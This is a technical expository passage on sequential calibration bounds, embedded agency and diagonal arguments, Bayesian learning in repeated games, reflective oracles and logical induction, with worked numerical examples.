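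A forecaster can sometimes improve its calibration by announcing a probability that it knows is wrong. Suppose it has rained on fewer than 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%, and the forecaster knows that today's chance of rain is 40%. Announcing 30% again will tend to raise the frequency of rain on those days towards 30%.

Qiao and Valiant turned such repairs into a board game in 2021, and Dagan and colleagues extended it in 2025. One player picks an empty cell in a row, and that cell represents today's chance of rain. The other player may erase minus signs to the left of the cell and plus signs to its right, and then must place a sign in it. A plus means that forecasts have been too low, and a minus means that they have been too high. The fewer signs the second player can leave on the board, the smaller the total error a forecaster can guarantee.

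Dagan and colleagues used this game to make the first improvement on T^(2/3) in more than two decades, but they did not calculate the new exponent. They also showed that no forecaster can guarantee total error growing more slowly than T^0.54389. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, found a better strategy for the board game and obtained an exponent of 0.662942288. If the constant factors were equal, this would reduce the total error over a million days from 10,000 to about 9,500.

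Dai and Fishelson's proof uses the minimax theorem, so it does not provide an efficient method. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) gives an efficient method with an error bound slightly better than T^(2/3). But its running time grows like T^(7/2) log T, which exceeds 10²² steps for a million days of forecasts.

For smooth calibration, the best possible rate is now known. In 2025 Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found a deterministic method whose forecasts over T days always differ from perfectly calibrated ones by a total of at most 2√T + 1. Over a million days the total is at most 2,001, an average of about 0.2 percentage points per day. In *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, Ji and Gu (2026) proved that no forecaster, even a randomised one, can improve on √T by more than a constant factor. They developed the proof partly with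 the language model GPT-6 Astra.

When the outcomes are fair coin flips, a forecaster can make the smooth calibration error grow much more slowly than √T, even though the number of heads typically differs from its expected value by about √T. The forecaster announces slightly more than 50% after an excess of heads and slightly less after a shortage.

Ji and Gu's weather makes rain more likely after an excess of rainy days, so this correction introduces new errors. If the game lasts a million days and there have so far been 100 more rainy days than forecast, the chance of rain is 57.5%. To reduce the excess, the forecaster must announce more than 57.5%. High forecasts then turn out too high and low ones too low, and a smooth test detects this pattern. If the excess ever reaches √T/3, or about 333 days, it rains on every remaining day, so the excess cannot shrink.

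Under a stricter test, the error returns to the classical rate. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* considers a forecaster who learns the true chance of rain each morning. The test measures the error separately on days when the forecast is well above this chance, well below it, or close to it. Dishonest forecasts no longer reduce the error, and the total in at least one group must be of order T^(2/3).

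| What the test examines | Best guarantee known | Proved lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| Each exact forecast | T^0.663 | T^0.544 |
| Forecasts combined smoothly | √T | √T |
| Each exact forecast, in groups that depend on the forecast | T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors | T^(2/3) |

### Calibrated but useless

Calibrated forecasts can be useless, like those of the forecaster who always says "30%". Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters in a place where it rains every second day. One alternates correctly between 100% and 0%, and the other always says 50%, the overall share of rainy days. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a *Brier score* (the average squared difference between forecast and outcome) of 0, and the second has a score of 0.25.

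If the test only compares overall averages, even absurd forecasts can pass. Vovk and colleagues describe a forecaster who announces 100% if there have been more rainy days so far than the forecasts predicted, 0% if there have been fewer, and either one if the totals are equal. The totals never differ by more than one day. But if rainy and dry days alternate, starting with rain, and the forecaster chooses 0% whenever the totals are equal, the forecast is 0% on every rainy day and 100% on every dry day.

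It helps to make the tests more detailed by letting a sceptic's stakes also depend on other information, such as a barometer reading. The forecasts must then match the observed frequencies for similar readings too.

Calibration is still useful when one person makes the forecasts and another uses them. A traveller who wants an umbrella when the chance of rain is above 70% can rely on calibrated forecasts in an unfamiliar city without studying their past record. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* describes an online retailer whose staff had learned to order more than an uncalibrated sales forecast suggested. When a more accurate and calibrated forecast replaced it, the company lost money until the staff adjusted. But a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can guarantee calibration, so a calibrated record alone is not evidence of expertise.

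### The coin must stay hidden

The guarantees for randomised forecasts assume that the day's weather does not depend on the day's draw. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, describe the usual opponent as one who sees everything the forecaster does except the randomisation. Belot notes that randomising makes no difference if nature can react to the forecast drawn. In the earlier example, an opponent who could see the draw would make it rain after a forecast of 40% and keep it dry after 50%. The sum of the squared gaps would then rise by 2.93 on average, instead of about 0.5.

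Kakade and Foster point out that with random rounding, an opponent who chooses the weather may know the forecast almost exactly, as long as they cannot tell which way it will be rounded. With a deterministic method that passes continuous tests, the forecaster doesn't need to hide anything, because the guarantee holds even if the opponent calculates every forecast in advance.

A computer that randomises usually takes its random numbers from a pseudorandom generator. An opponent who knows the program and the seed can compute every draw before choosing the weather. To this opponent, the program and seed are a deterministic forecaster, which Dawid's weather defeats. If the generator is secure and the seed stays secret, an opponent with limited computing time should do no better than against real coin tosses. If the opponent did do better, running the whole game would efficiently distinguish the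 generator's output from coin tosses, which contradicts the generator's security.

With real coin tosses, the forecaster is calibrated with probability 1, up to the error from the grid, on any sequence fixed in advance. There are only countably many computable sequences, so with probability 1 the same tosses keep it calibrated on all of them. No program can generate such tosses, because the forecaster would then be computable and deterministic, and every such forecaster is miscalibrated on some computable sequence.

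## When the environment contains the predictor

An opponent who computes a forecaster's draws in advance must run the forecaster's program, so the world the forecaster is trying to predict contains a copy of the forecaster. *Embedded Agency* contrasts such a world with a video game. A clever enough player outside the game could hold the whole game in mind, along with every other game it might be. An agent inside its world cannot straightforwardly do this, because the world is larger than the agent and includes it.

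### The argument from embedding

The argument that an agent inside its world cannot have a realizable prior, one that gives positive weight to the true environment, rests on four premises:

1. A Bayesian agent has to calculate the probability that each of its hypotheses gives to the next observation, so it can consider only hypotheses that it has time to run.
2. Running the agent takes longer than running any one of its hypotheses, because the agent runs them all and averages the results.
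3. The world may contain the agent itself, or another agent with as much computing power, and the observations may depend on that agent's calculations.
4. Calculating the correct probabilities for those observations takes at least as much work as that agent does.

In such a world, the true hypothesis takes longer to run than any hypothesis the agent can consider, so the agent's prior gives it no weight.

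For example, a predictor that runs the first n programs for about n² steps each uses about a billion steps at n = 1,000. A hypothesis that has to run this predictor also needs about a billion steps, but it gets only about a million. If every program got a billion steps, the predictor would need a trillion.

The third premise is easy to satisfy. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) models the environment as a universal computer that runs the agent as one of its programs. Such a computer can also run a second copy of the agent.

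Unlimited computing power does not remove the problem. AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by Marcus Hutter, chooses its actions using a mixture like Solomonoff's over all semi-computable environments. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers. An environment that contains a second AIXI may therefore not be semi-computable, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that theorems that assume realizability do not apply in that case. This doesn't prove that AIXI would do badly there. A simple way to embed AIXI is to have the mixture predict AIXI's actions as well as its observations, and researchers have usually assumed, without proof, that this version fails.

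The fourth premise is the weakest. An agent might calculate for an hour and then always output 0, which the hypothesis "always 0" would predict immediately. Counting steps cannot rule out such shortcuts, but the diagonal argument can when the next bit is always the one the agent considers less likely. The data are then the agent's own diagonal sequence, which its mixture always omits.

### Describing a world without being able to predict it

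Limited memory is a less serious obstacle than it seems. A complete record of the world would include the agent's entire memory, which cannot fit inside a part of that memory unless it can be compressed. But a description of the agent's program may be short. A computer with a gigabyte of memory can store the one-megabyte program that controls it, and by Kleene's recursion theorem a program can obtain its own text. *Embedded Agency* allows that an agent might know the true laws of physics and the initial state of the universe, yet be able to work out their consequences only very roughly. Demski and Garrabrant call this *logical uncertainty*.

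To update its weights, a Bayesian agent must know what probability each hypothesis gave to the bit that occurred. The hypothesis "the next bit is the one I consider less likely" is easy to state, but giving it positive weight can make the agent's forecast impossible to define. Suppose this hypothesis has weight 0.2 and the rest of the mixture forecasts a 1 with probability 0.5. If the agent's overall forecast is below one half, the hypothesis assigns probability 1 to a 1, so the forecast should be 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. If the forecast is one half or more, the hypothesis assigns probability 0 to a 1, so the forecast should be 0.4. Each result contradicts the assumption that produced it. Reflective oracles avoid this by letting the hypothesis's prediction be random when the forecast is exactly one half.

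*Embedded Agency* says that, for this reason, assuming realizability may be inconsistent in games, whereas in ordinary learning problems it is usually at worst unrealistic.

An agent can also predict a world that it cannot describe. If an enormous machine prints 010101…, a predictor only has to alternate between 0 and 1.

### Three ways to share a world with a copy

Suppose a computer in the next room runs a copy of the predictor but has no effect on the data. A full description of both rooms may exceed the predictor's budget, but a hypothesis about the data doesn't have to include the copy. The regret bound and the consistency theorem therefore apply as usual.

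But if the copy's output determines the data and the environment acts against the forecast, the diagonal argument applies, and a total predictor can be wrong every time. Demski and Garrabrant's example is someone who maps the route of an unfinished road while the builders, who can see the map, build the road to prove it wrong. Hidden random draws can restore calibration, but they cannot make the guesses right more than half the time if the builders know the probabilities.

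An environment can also make forecasts come true. If the next bit is always the one to which Laplace's rule gives the higher probability, or 0 if there is a tie, the sequence is 0000…. The rule never guesses wrong, and after n bits the probability it gives to a 1 has fallen to 1/(n + 2). This is little evidence of the rule's skill, because a predictor that always guesses 1 would be equally successful if the environment followed its guesses and produced 1111….

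When forecasts only partly fulfil themselves, a correct forecast may not get the best score. Suppose a forecast of a bank failure makes customers withdraw their money, so that the bank fails with probability 0.2 + 0.5x after a forecast of x. A forecast of 40% is correct, because the bank then fails with probability 0.4, and its expected squared error is 0.24. A forecast of 0% is wrong, because the bank then fails with probability 0.2, but its expected squared error is only 0.20. A forecaster who wants the best score will therefore announce 0%.

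Squared error is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that the true probability earns the best expected score as long as the forecast does not affect the outcome. In the online discussion *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, one commenter explains that a forecaster who does affect the outcome can improve the score either by being more accurate or by making the outcome more predictable. A dishonest forecast may therefore earn the best score.

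### Two learners play matching pennies

Suppose two Bayesian learners play matching pennies forever. The matcher wins a round if the coins match, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. Each player is part of the other's environment, and their interests are opposed.

Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, gives each player a prior over only three strategies for the other: always heads, always tails, and a fair coin toss every round. A player who sees heads in the first round rules out always tails, and one who sees tails rules out always heads. A natural best reply for the matcher is then to show whatever the mismatcher showed in the first round, forever, and for the mismatcher to show the opposite of the matcher's first coin, forever. Neither strategy is among the three the other player considers.

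Suppose both show heads in the first round. From then on the matcher shows heads and the mismatcher shows tails, so the mismatcher wins every round. After the second round, the matcher has seen both heads and tails, so it becomes certain that the mismatcher is tossing a fair coin. No run of tails, however long, can change this belief. Heads and tails are equally good choices against a fair coin, so showing heads remains a best reply to the matcher's beliefs.

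A wider range of hypotheses does not necessarily help. Suppose each player thinks the other is tossing a coin with a fixed but unknown bias and forecasts the next toss with Laplace's rule. Nachbar notes that the classic learning model *fictitious play* assumes roughly this kind of belief. If both players show heads whenever their forecast is one half, they play HH once, HT twice, TT three times, TH four times, HH five times, and so on, with the matcher's coin listed first and each run one round longer than the last. Both players' forecasts tend to one half, which is also the long-run share of heads. But neither player is randomizing, and an onlooker who notices the pattern could predict every round.

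### The grain of truth

The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that such players do learn to predict the course of play, with probability 1, if each has a grain of truth, meaning a prior that gives positive weight to the other's actual strategy. Their theorem covers games repeated forever, and it assumes that the players know their own payoffs, see all past moves, discount future payoffs at a fixed rate, and always play a best reply to their beliefs. Their play also comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to toss fair coins.

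Priors that meet this condition are hard to find. Suppose each player gives positive weight to exactly the deterministic strategies that some program can carry out within a time limit. Suppose also that the limit is loose enough that reversing a program's moves never exceeds it, as with polynomial time.

If the matcher had a deterministic best reply S within the time limit, the strategy "show the opposite of what S shows" would also be within the limit, and S would lose to it every round. But the matcher's prior gives this opposing strategy positive weight, so if the mismatcher used it, the matcher would eventually predict its moves with near certainty. Following S would then mean choosing to lose, when tossing a coin would break even on average. So S is not a best reply, and every deterministic best reply must exceed the time limit. The same reasoning applies to the mismatcher. If both play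 such best replies, neither has a grain of truth.

Nachbar's theorem extends this to many other games. It concerns two players in a repeated game with discounted payoffs, where neither player has an action that is always at least as good as every other. Each player has a set of *conventional* strategies, such as those below some limit on complexity. Nachbar requires these sets to be *neutral*, meaning that they do not depend on the payoffs, treat both players alike and all actions alike, and do not shrink when a player gets more actions. A neutral set also includes trivial variants of its strategies, such as those with heads and tails swapped, and a deterministic version of each random strategy.

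If both players have the same number of actions, neither can have beliefs that both let them predict every conventional opponent and make some conventional strategy a best reply. This holds in matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors however much the players value the future, and in the other games the theorem covers if the players are impatient enough. Nachbar (1997) concludes that each player will choose a strategy that the opponent was certain they would not play.

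Adding more strategies only makes the best reply more complicated. Nachbar also considers priors that give positive weight to every computable strategy. No program can calculate such a prior, for the same reason that none can list the total predictors. In the games covered by the theorem, no computable strategy is close to a best reply to these beliefs after every history. A player that is a computer program must therefore leave some computable strategies out of its prior.

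Some small sets of strategies do contain their own best replies. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each strategy in the set cooperates until a certain round or until the other player defects, then defects forever. Whatever weights a player gives these strategies, the best reply is also in the set. But if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best reply is no longer in the set. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles to construct a much larger set that contains its own best replies.

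Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that Nachbar's requirement is too strong, because players need to be able to predict only optimal play, not every conventional strategy. Norman shows that, under this weaker requirement, Bayesian players can learn an equilibrium in a class of games that includes coordination games, in which the players gain by making compatible choices. Coordination is a more favourable case than matching pennies, because a player who is predicted correctly has no reason to change course.

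### Rational players with private payoffs

Nachbar restricts what players believe. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, instead make assumptions about the game and allow any beliefs and any way of learning from past moves. Two players with exactly opposed interests play a game in which every equilibrium requires them to randomise over all their actions. A small random amount is added to each payoff once, before play begins, and each player learns only their own payoffs. Both players then maximise their discounted payoffs exactly.

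If the random amounts are small enough, for almost all payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other. More precisely, the average squared difference between that player's forecasts and the other's actual probabilities does not tend to zero. Play also does not come close to a Nash equilibrium.

The proof is short for players who care only about the current round. Two such players might play matching pennies for four different prizes. The matcher gets an ice cream cone if both coins show heads and a milkshake if both show tails. If the coins differ, the mismatcher gets a coke or a bag of chips. Neither player knows how much the other likes each prize.

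If both players forecast well and one is certain to show heads, the other predicts this and is certain to choose the winning reply. The first player predicts that reply and would rather show tails, which contradicts the certainty of heads. So at least one player must be randomising. But a rational player randomises only when both choices are exactly equally good. If the mismatcher thinks the matcher will show heads with probability 0.127, the choices are equally good only if the values of the prizes satisfy a particular equation exactly. Only finitely many forecasts are possible at a given round, because each depends on the moves so far, so the chance that randomly drawn values satisfy any of the corresponding equations is zero.

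Players who care about the future are harder to analyse because they may accept a loss now to influence later rounds. Foster and Young show that good forecasts would still require both players to randomise for many rounds in a row, which again has probability zero.

The argument requires players to optimise exactly, so the theorem does not cover players who toss a coin when two choices are almost equally good. It also does not contradict the guarantees for calibration, because a forecaster may match the long-run frequencies of heads, as in fictitious play, without knowing what the opponent will do next.

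### Can a person always foil a predictor?

Philosophers debated a similar problem in the 1960s. *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) imagines a person whose strongest wish is to prove a predictor wrong. The person has at least two options, knows all the information the predictor has, and can work out its consequences before choosing. If the information implied that the person would choose a certain option, the person would work this out and choose another, so the information cannot support a correct prediction.

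Scriven concluded that human behaviour need not be predictable even if exact laws govern it, although we could still explain a choice afterwards. He compared the result to Gödel's theorem. Learning more about a person makes some of their choices predictable, but if that person learns the same things, they gain new ways to be unpredictable.

Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, pointed out that Scriven's argument depends on an unstated premise, that both the predictor and the person avoiding prediction, whom they call the avoider, have enough time to finish their calculations. The more one of them calculates, the more work the other has to do. Suppose that each has to simulate the other and therefore needs more steps than the other uses. Then they can't both finish, however many steps each is given. If the predictor has two million steps and the avoider one million,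 the predictor can finish, but the avoider never finds out what to avoid. If we swap the numbers, the predictor runs out of time and has to guess, and the avoider can work out the guess and do the opposite.

Giving the predictor and the avoider unlimited time does not help, because each could then wait forever for the other. Lewis and Richardson accept that for every predictor there could be an avoider who defeats it, but they reject the stronger claim that some avoider could defeat every predictor. The same distinction applies to sequences, since every total predictor fails on its own diagonal sequence, but no computable sequence defeats every total predictor.

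Their reply works against an avoider who must reconstruct a secret prediction, but one who can see the prediction hardly needs to calculate. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* argues that a machine that defies predictions can be built even if determinism is true. For example, we could wire a lamp to turn on when a screen shows "off" and to turn off when it shows "on". A predictor that knows the wiring perfectly still cannot display a correct prediction, though it could write one on a hidden piece of paper. Scriven also notes that someone with n options can foil at most n − 1 predictors at once. With two options, if one predictor predicts "left" and another predicts "right", one of them will be correct.

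### Public forecasts that come true

Most people who react to a forecast are not trying to prove it wrong. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) proved that a public forecast can be correct if people's behaviour changes continuously with the forecast. The forecaster has to announce a fixed point, which is a forecast that is correct once people have reacted to it.

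Suppose 62% of voters would support a candidate if nobody published a forecast above 50%, but each percentage point above 50% in a published forecast lowers the candidate's support by half a point. If a pollster announces 62%, the candidate gets only 56%. If the pollster announces 58%, the candidate loses four points and gets exactly 58%.

Scriven objected to a similar argument by the economist Herbert Simon, pointing out that voters' responses may jump at 50%, where the predicted winner changes. Suppose 55% of voters support a candidate, but a tenth of the electorate will switch to the other side if the forecast shows the candidate winning. A forecast above 50% then leads to a result of 45%, and any other forecast leads to 55%, so no forecast is correct. Oakes's weather has the same kind of jump. Scriven added that the pollster succeeds only by knowing both the original level of support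 and how voters will respond. A rich voter who paid for the same research could make an exact forecast wrong.

Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, later showed that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. But *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* proves that efficient, accurate prediction of social events is always possible, regardless of how the predictions influence the data. The proof uses *outcome indistinguishability*, a standard that, like calibration, requires forecasts to pass a set of statistical tests. A forecaster can meet such a standard without knowing what will happen in each case.

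### From a possible environment to the actual one

The main objection to applying these results to a real agent is that most of them show only that some environment would defeat it, and its actual environment may be harmless. Nachbar makes the same point about his own theorem, which shows that players may fail to predict each other but not that they are likely to fail.

We can conclude that an agent's prior is not realizable only if we also assume that its observations depend on some calculation that none of its hypotheses reproduces. The environment doesn't have to contain a copy of the agent for this to hold, since a pseudorandom generator with a long secret seed may be enough. The presence of a copy doesn't guarantee it either, since a copy in the next room may affect nothing the agent observes.

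We can conclude that a predictor will keep failing as it does on its diagonal sequence only if we also assume that something in the environment sees its forecasts, or can work them out in time, and keeps acting against them. This is plausible in poker or war, where being predictable is a disadvantage, but there is no reason to expect it of the weather. Unlike the other results, Foster and Young's theorem derives failure from assumptions about the actual players, namely that they have opposed interests and private payoffs and optimise exactly.

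The regret bound on an agent's predictions holds even without realizability. Demski and Garrabrant point out that there is no such general guarantee for its actions, since the known optimality results for AIXI assume realizability. From the third round on, for example, the matcher who faces endless tails forecasts as well as the fair-coin hypothesis, the only one on the list that fits the data, but still loses every round.

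## Predictors designed for environments that contain them

Several theories describe predictors for worlds that contain the predictors themselves. A useful test for them is a *contrary program*, which obtains a predictor's forecast of its output and then outputs the opposite. A reflective oracle gives the correct probability for such a program's output, but no program can compute the oracle's answers. A logical inductor is computable, and its probabilities for a statement that is contrary in the same way settle near a sensible value, but it cannot predict whether the statement will be true. An infra-Bayesian agent makes no specific prediction about the contrary program and gets as much reward as it can from the parts of the world it can model.

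### Reflective oracles

If two programs play matching pennies and each runs the other's code to predict its move, neither ever finishes. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, point out that a halting oracle doesn't solve this problem, because a program with a halting oracle can predict ordinary programs but cannot, in general, predict another program with the same oracle.

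A *reflective oracle* answers questions about programs that may toss coins and query the oracle. Each question is whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than a given fraction p. The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is greater than p and "no" if it is less. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, and may choose between them at random.

Suppose a contrary program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the oracle returns "yes" and 1 if it returns "no". If the probability of a 1 were greater than one half, the oracle would always return "yes" and the program would never output 1. If the probability were less than one half, the oracle would always return "no" and the program would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability is exactly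 one half, and the oracle must return "yes" half the time. If the program uses 0.8 instead of one half in its query, the same reasoning shows that it outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and that the oracle returns "yes" 20% of the time.

The oracle makes a new random draw for each query, so a contrary program that runs again at every step produces fair coin flips. A forecast of one half is then correct, and no predictor with access to the same oracle can do better on average. For any diagonal sequence, by contrast, some other total predictor predicts it perfectly.

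Random answers also remove the contradiction from a mixture that includes the hypothesis "the next bit is the one to which this mixture assigns lower probability". Suppose this hypothesis has weight 0.2 and the rest of the mixture forecasts a 1 with probability 0.55. The rest then contributes 0.44 to the overall forecast. If the hypothesis outputs 1 with probability 0.3, it contributes another 0.06, and the total is exactly one half. The oracle may answer at random when the total is one half, so the hypothesis can output 1 with probability 0.3. If the rest of the mixture forecast a 1 with probability 0.7, it would contribute 0.56 by itself, so 1 would be the likelier bit and the hypothesis would output 0.

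The oracle also handles programs that never answer. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever. The oracle assigns 1 a probability between 0.3 and 0.5, and assigns 0 the remainder. This turns every such semi-measure into a probability measure. A program with the oracle can therefore average over all programs without determining which ones stop, and the resulting mixture is itself one of the measures being averaged.

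### How to approximate the oracle

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that reflective oracles exist, but their proof doesn't show how to find one. Leike and colleagues gave a procedure that converges to one. It numbers all possible questions, and at stage k it works on the first k of them:

1. For each question, choose a probability of answering "yes" from the multiples of 1/2ᵏ, staying close to the choice made at the previous stage.
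2. Run the programs named in the questions for k steps, and check that their behaviour so far does not contradict the chosen answers.
3. If the choices pass, go on to the next stage. If no choices pass, go back and change an earlier one.

Each stage has finitely many options, so the procedure revisits it only finitely many times, and every choice eventually becomes permanent. The oracle is therefore limit-computable, although there is no general way to tell when a choice has become permanent.

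A reflective oracle is therefore weaker than a halting oracle. Suppose that programs could decide with certainty which programs halt, whichever reflective oracle they used. A program using the limit-computable oracle could then calculate how that oracle would answer a question about the program itself, and do the opposite without any randomness. The oracle's answer would be wrong, which is impossible.

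Programs that share a reflective oracle can predict one another using only that oracle, so they don't need a hierarchy of increasingly strong oracles, as they would with halting oracles.

The theory gives up computability in return, and a computable approximation to the oracle again yields a predictor with its own diagonal sequence.

### A grain of truth for players of equal power

An agent with two actions can choose between them with a single oracle query. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the actions have expected rewards u and v. The agent asks whether a program that outputs 1 with probability (u − v + 1)/2 has a greater than one-half chance of outputting 1, and takes the first action if the answer is yes. With expected rewards of 0.8 and 0.5, the probability is 0.65, so the agent takes the first action. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, which does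 no harm.

In matching pennies, these random answers produce the equilibrium. If the mismatcher showed heads with probability 0.6, the matcher's best choice would be heads, and the oracle's answers would lead it to show heads every time. The mismatcher's best choice would then be tails, so it would never show heads, contradicting the assumed 0.6. The only consistent answers make both players show heads exactly half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that in any game where each player acts once, agents built this way play a Nash equilibrium, and each Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle.

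Leike and colleagues extend this to players who must learn about each other. They consider every strategy that a program can carry out with a given reflective oracle, including all computable strategies. A mixture over this set gives positive weight to each strategy in it, and the set also contains a best reply to the mixture. This leads to the *grain-of-truth theorem*, which states that a player with such a prior gives positive weight to its opponents' actual strategies, even when the opponents are Bayesians of the same design.

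The 2016 paper stated that, by Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, such players must approach a Nash equilibrium in repeated games. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, by Cole Wyeth, Hutter and two of the 2016 authors, says that the earlier paper had not fully formulated or proved this result. It supplies the proof for repeated games with computable payoffs, under Kalai and Lehrer's conditions. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up randomising almost evenly, even though a Bayesian always has a best reply without randomness.

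The result does not contradict Nachbar's theorem, which assumes that the set of strategies contains a deterministic version of every random strategy in it. This set has no deterministic version of the contrary strategy, which in round t uses the oracle to find the move the t-th program is more likely to make, then makes the other one. Every deterministic strategy in the set is somewhere on the list of programs. If it is number 50, the contrary strategy is certain to make a different move in round 50.

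Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply either, because it relies on random payoffs that almost never make two actions equally good. Wyeth and colleagues explain that with computable payoffs, the oracle can make two actions exactly equally good through the answers it assigns to programs that run forever.

A grain of truth is not enough if the players don't know what game they are playing. Leike and colleagues describe a matcher who repeats heads, heads, tails forever and a mismatcher who always shows heads. The mismatcher wins only a third of the rounds and could easily do better. But if its prior makes a permanent end to all rewards seem nearly certain after any change of strategy, it never tries one and so never learns that this belief is wrong.

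*Thompson sampling* avoids this problem. The agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current weights, acts for a while as though that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. The random draws make it explore enough to learn. In every computable game, if all players do this, the probability that a given player is within any chosen margin of a best reply tends to 1. The strategies are limit-computable, but the theorem gives no bound on how long this convergence takes.

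All these results assume that the players use the same reflective oracle. Different oracles can select different equilibria, so two drivers who must each choose a side of the road could both act rationally by their own oracles and still collide. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption in general, though they suggest that it may suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. This assumption seems the weakest point of the theory, because a shared oracle already solves much of the coordination problem that the players are supposed to solve by learning.

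### Agents that predict their own actions

A shared oracle is easier to defend when a single agent uses it to predict both the world and its own behaviour. An agent might choose its next action by forecasting what it will do afterwards, instead of planning every later step. Earlier work on such an agent, called Self-AIXI, assumed that its actual strategy was among those it considered possible. Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct a set of strategies for which this assumption holds.

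Alexander Meulemans and colleagues develop the idea further in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agents' hypotheses describe whole universes, including the agent itself. With a reflective oracle, the agents can consider all computable universes and still have a grain of truth, so their predictions of each other are consistent.

Because such an agent predicts itself together with everything else, it can treat its own choices as evidence about what other agents will do. Suppose two copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma once. If each copy treats its own choice as evidence about the other's, it expects the other to cooperate if it does, so it cooperates. Under standard game theory, both should defect, because neither choice causes the other. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents come to play what they call a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each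 agent's strategy is best given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to it.

They also argue that a prior favouring short programs leads naturally to such beliefs. If an agent's program is a million bits long, the description of a universe with two copies of it has to include those bits only once, while two unrelated agents of that size would take about two million bits to describe. The prior therefore gives more weight to universes whose inhabitants resemble one another. This explains why the agent would expect similarity, but doesn't settle the older dispute over whether it is rational to treat one's own choice as evidence.

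### A market in mathematical statements

Logical induction needs no oracle. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what other programs output, and revises them every day. Standard probability theory cannot represent uncertainty about the result of a computation. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of the sum.

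The theory treats probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 70% corresponds to a price of 70 cents. A slow process proves and outputs theorems while traders buy and sell shares at the current prices.

A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. We calculate these by valuing its shares in every way that the theorems proved so far allow. Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. Once the statement is proved, the trader gains 50 cents a day forever, and it has risked only the money it spent before then.

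Traders can also profit from statements that nobody ever proves. Suppose a trader buys ten shares in one statement at 20 cents each and ten in another at 30 cents each, for a total of $5. If the process then proves that at least one of the statements is true, the shares are together worth at least $10.

A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit. An efficient trader is one that computes its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist and derive many of their properties from the no-exploitation requirement alone.

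For example, suppose an efficient program writes out a sequence of theorems whose proofs get longer very quickly. For large enough n, the price of the n-th theorem is close to $1 by day n, even if its proof won't appear for centuries. Otherwise a trader could keep buying these theorems cheaply and profit when the proofs appear. If no efficient method predicts the digits of π, the inductor treats them as random, and the price of "the n-th digit is a 7" tends to 10 cents.

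### A statement about its own price

The contrary program now becomes the statement "the price of this statement on day n is below 80 cents". A standard technique from logic, similar to Kleene's recursion theorem, lets us write such a statement for every n. The table shows what a trader would gain by buying or selling one share on day n.

| Price on day n | Statement | Gain from buying | Gain from selling |
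|---|---|---|---|
| 70 cents | true | +30 cents | −30 cents |
| 79 cents | true | +21 cents | −21 cents |
| 80 cents | false | −80 cents | +80 cents |
| 90 cents | false | −90 cents | +90 cents |

No price is exactly right, since a true statement is worth $1 and a false one is worth nothing. But the price must tend to 80 cents as n grows. Suppose it were below 79 cents on infinitely many days. A trader could buy one share on such a day and wait until the process proves the statement, which it eventually does because the prices are computable. The trader would then collect $1, gaining at least 21 cents, and start again. It would never have more than 79 cents at risk, so it would exploit the market.

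If the price were above 81 cents infinitely often, a trader could sell one share each time, receiving at least 81 cents and risking at most the 19 cents it would have to add if the statement were true. Since no efficient trader can exploit the market, the price must eventually stay between 79 and 81 cents. The same argument works for any smaller margin, and for any threshold p in place of 80 cents.

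The price may be slightly above 80 cents on some days and slightly below on others, so some of the statements are true and others false. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the share of true statements returns arbitrarily close to 80% again and again. An efficient trader would buy if the statements appeared to be true more often than that, and sell if they appeared to be true less often. The reflective oracle gives the same number, since the program that queries it about 0.8 outputs 1 with probability 0.8.

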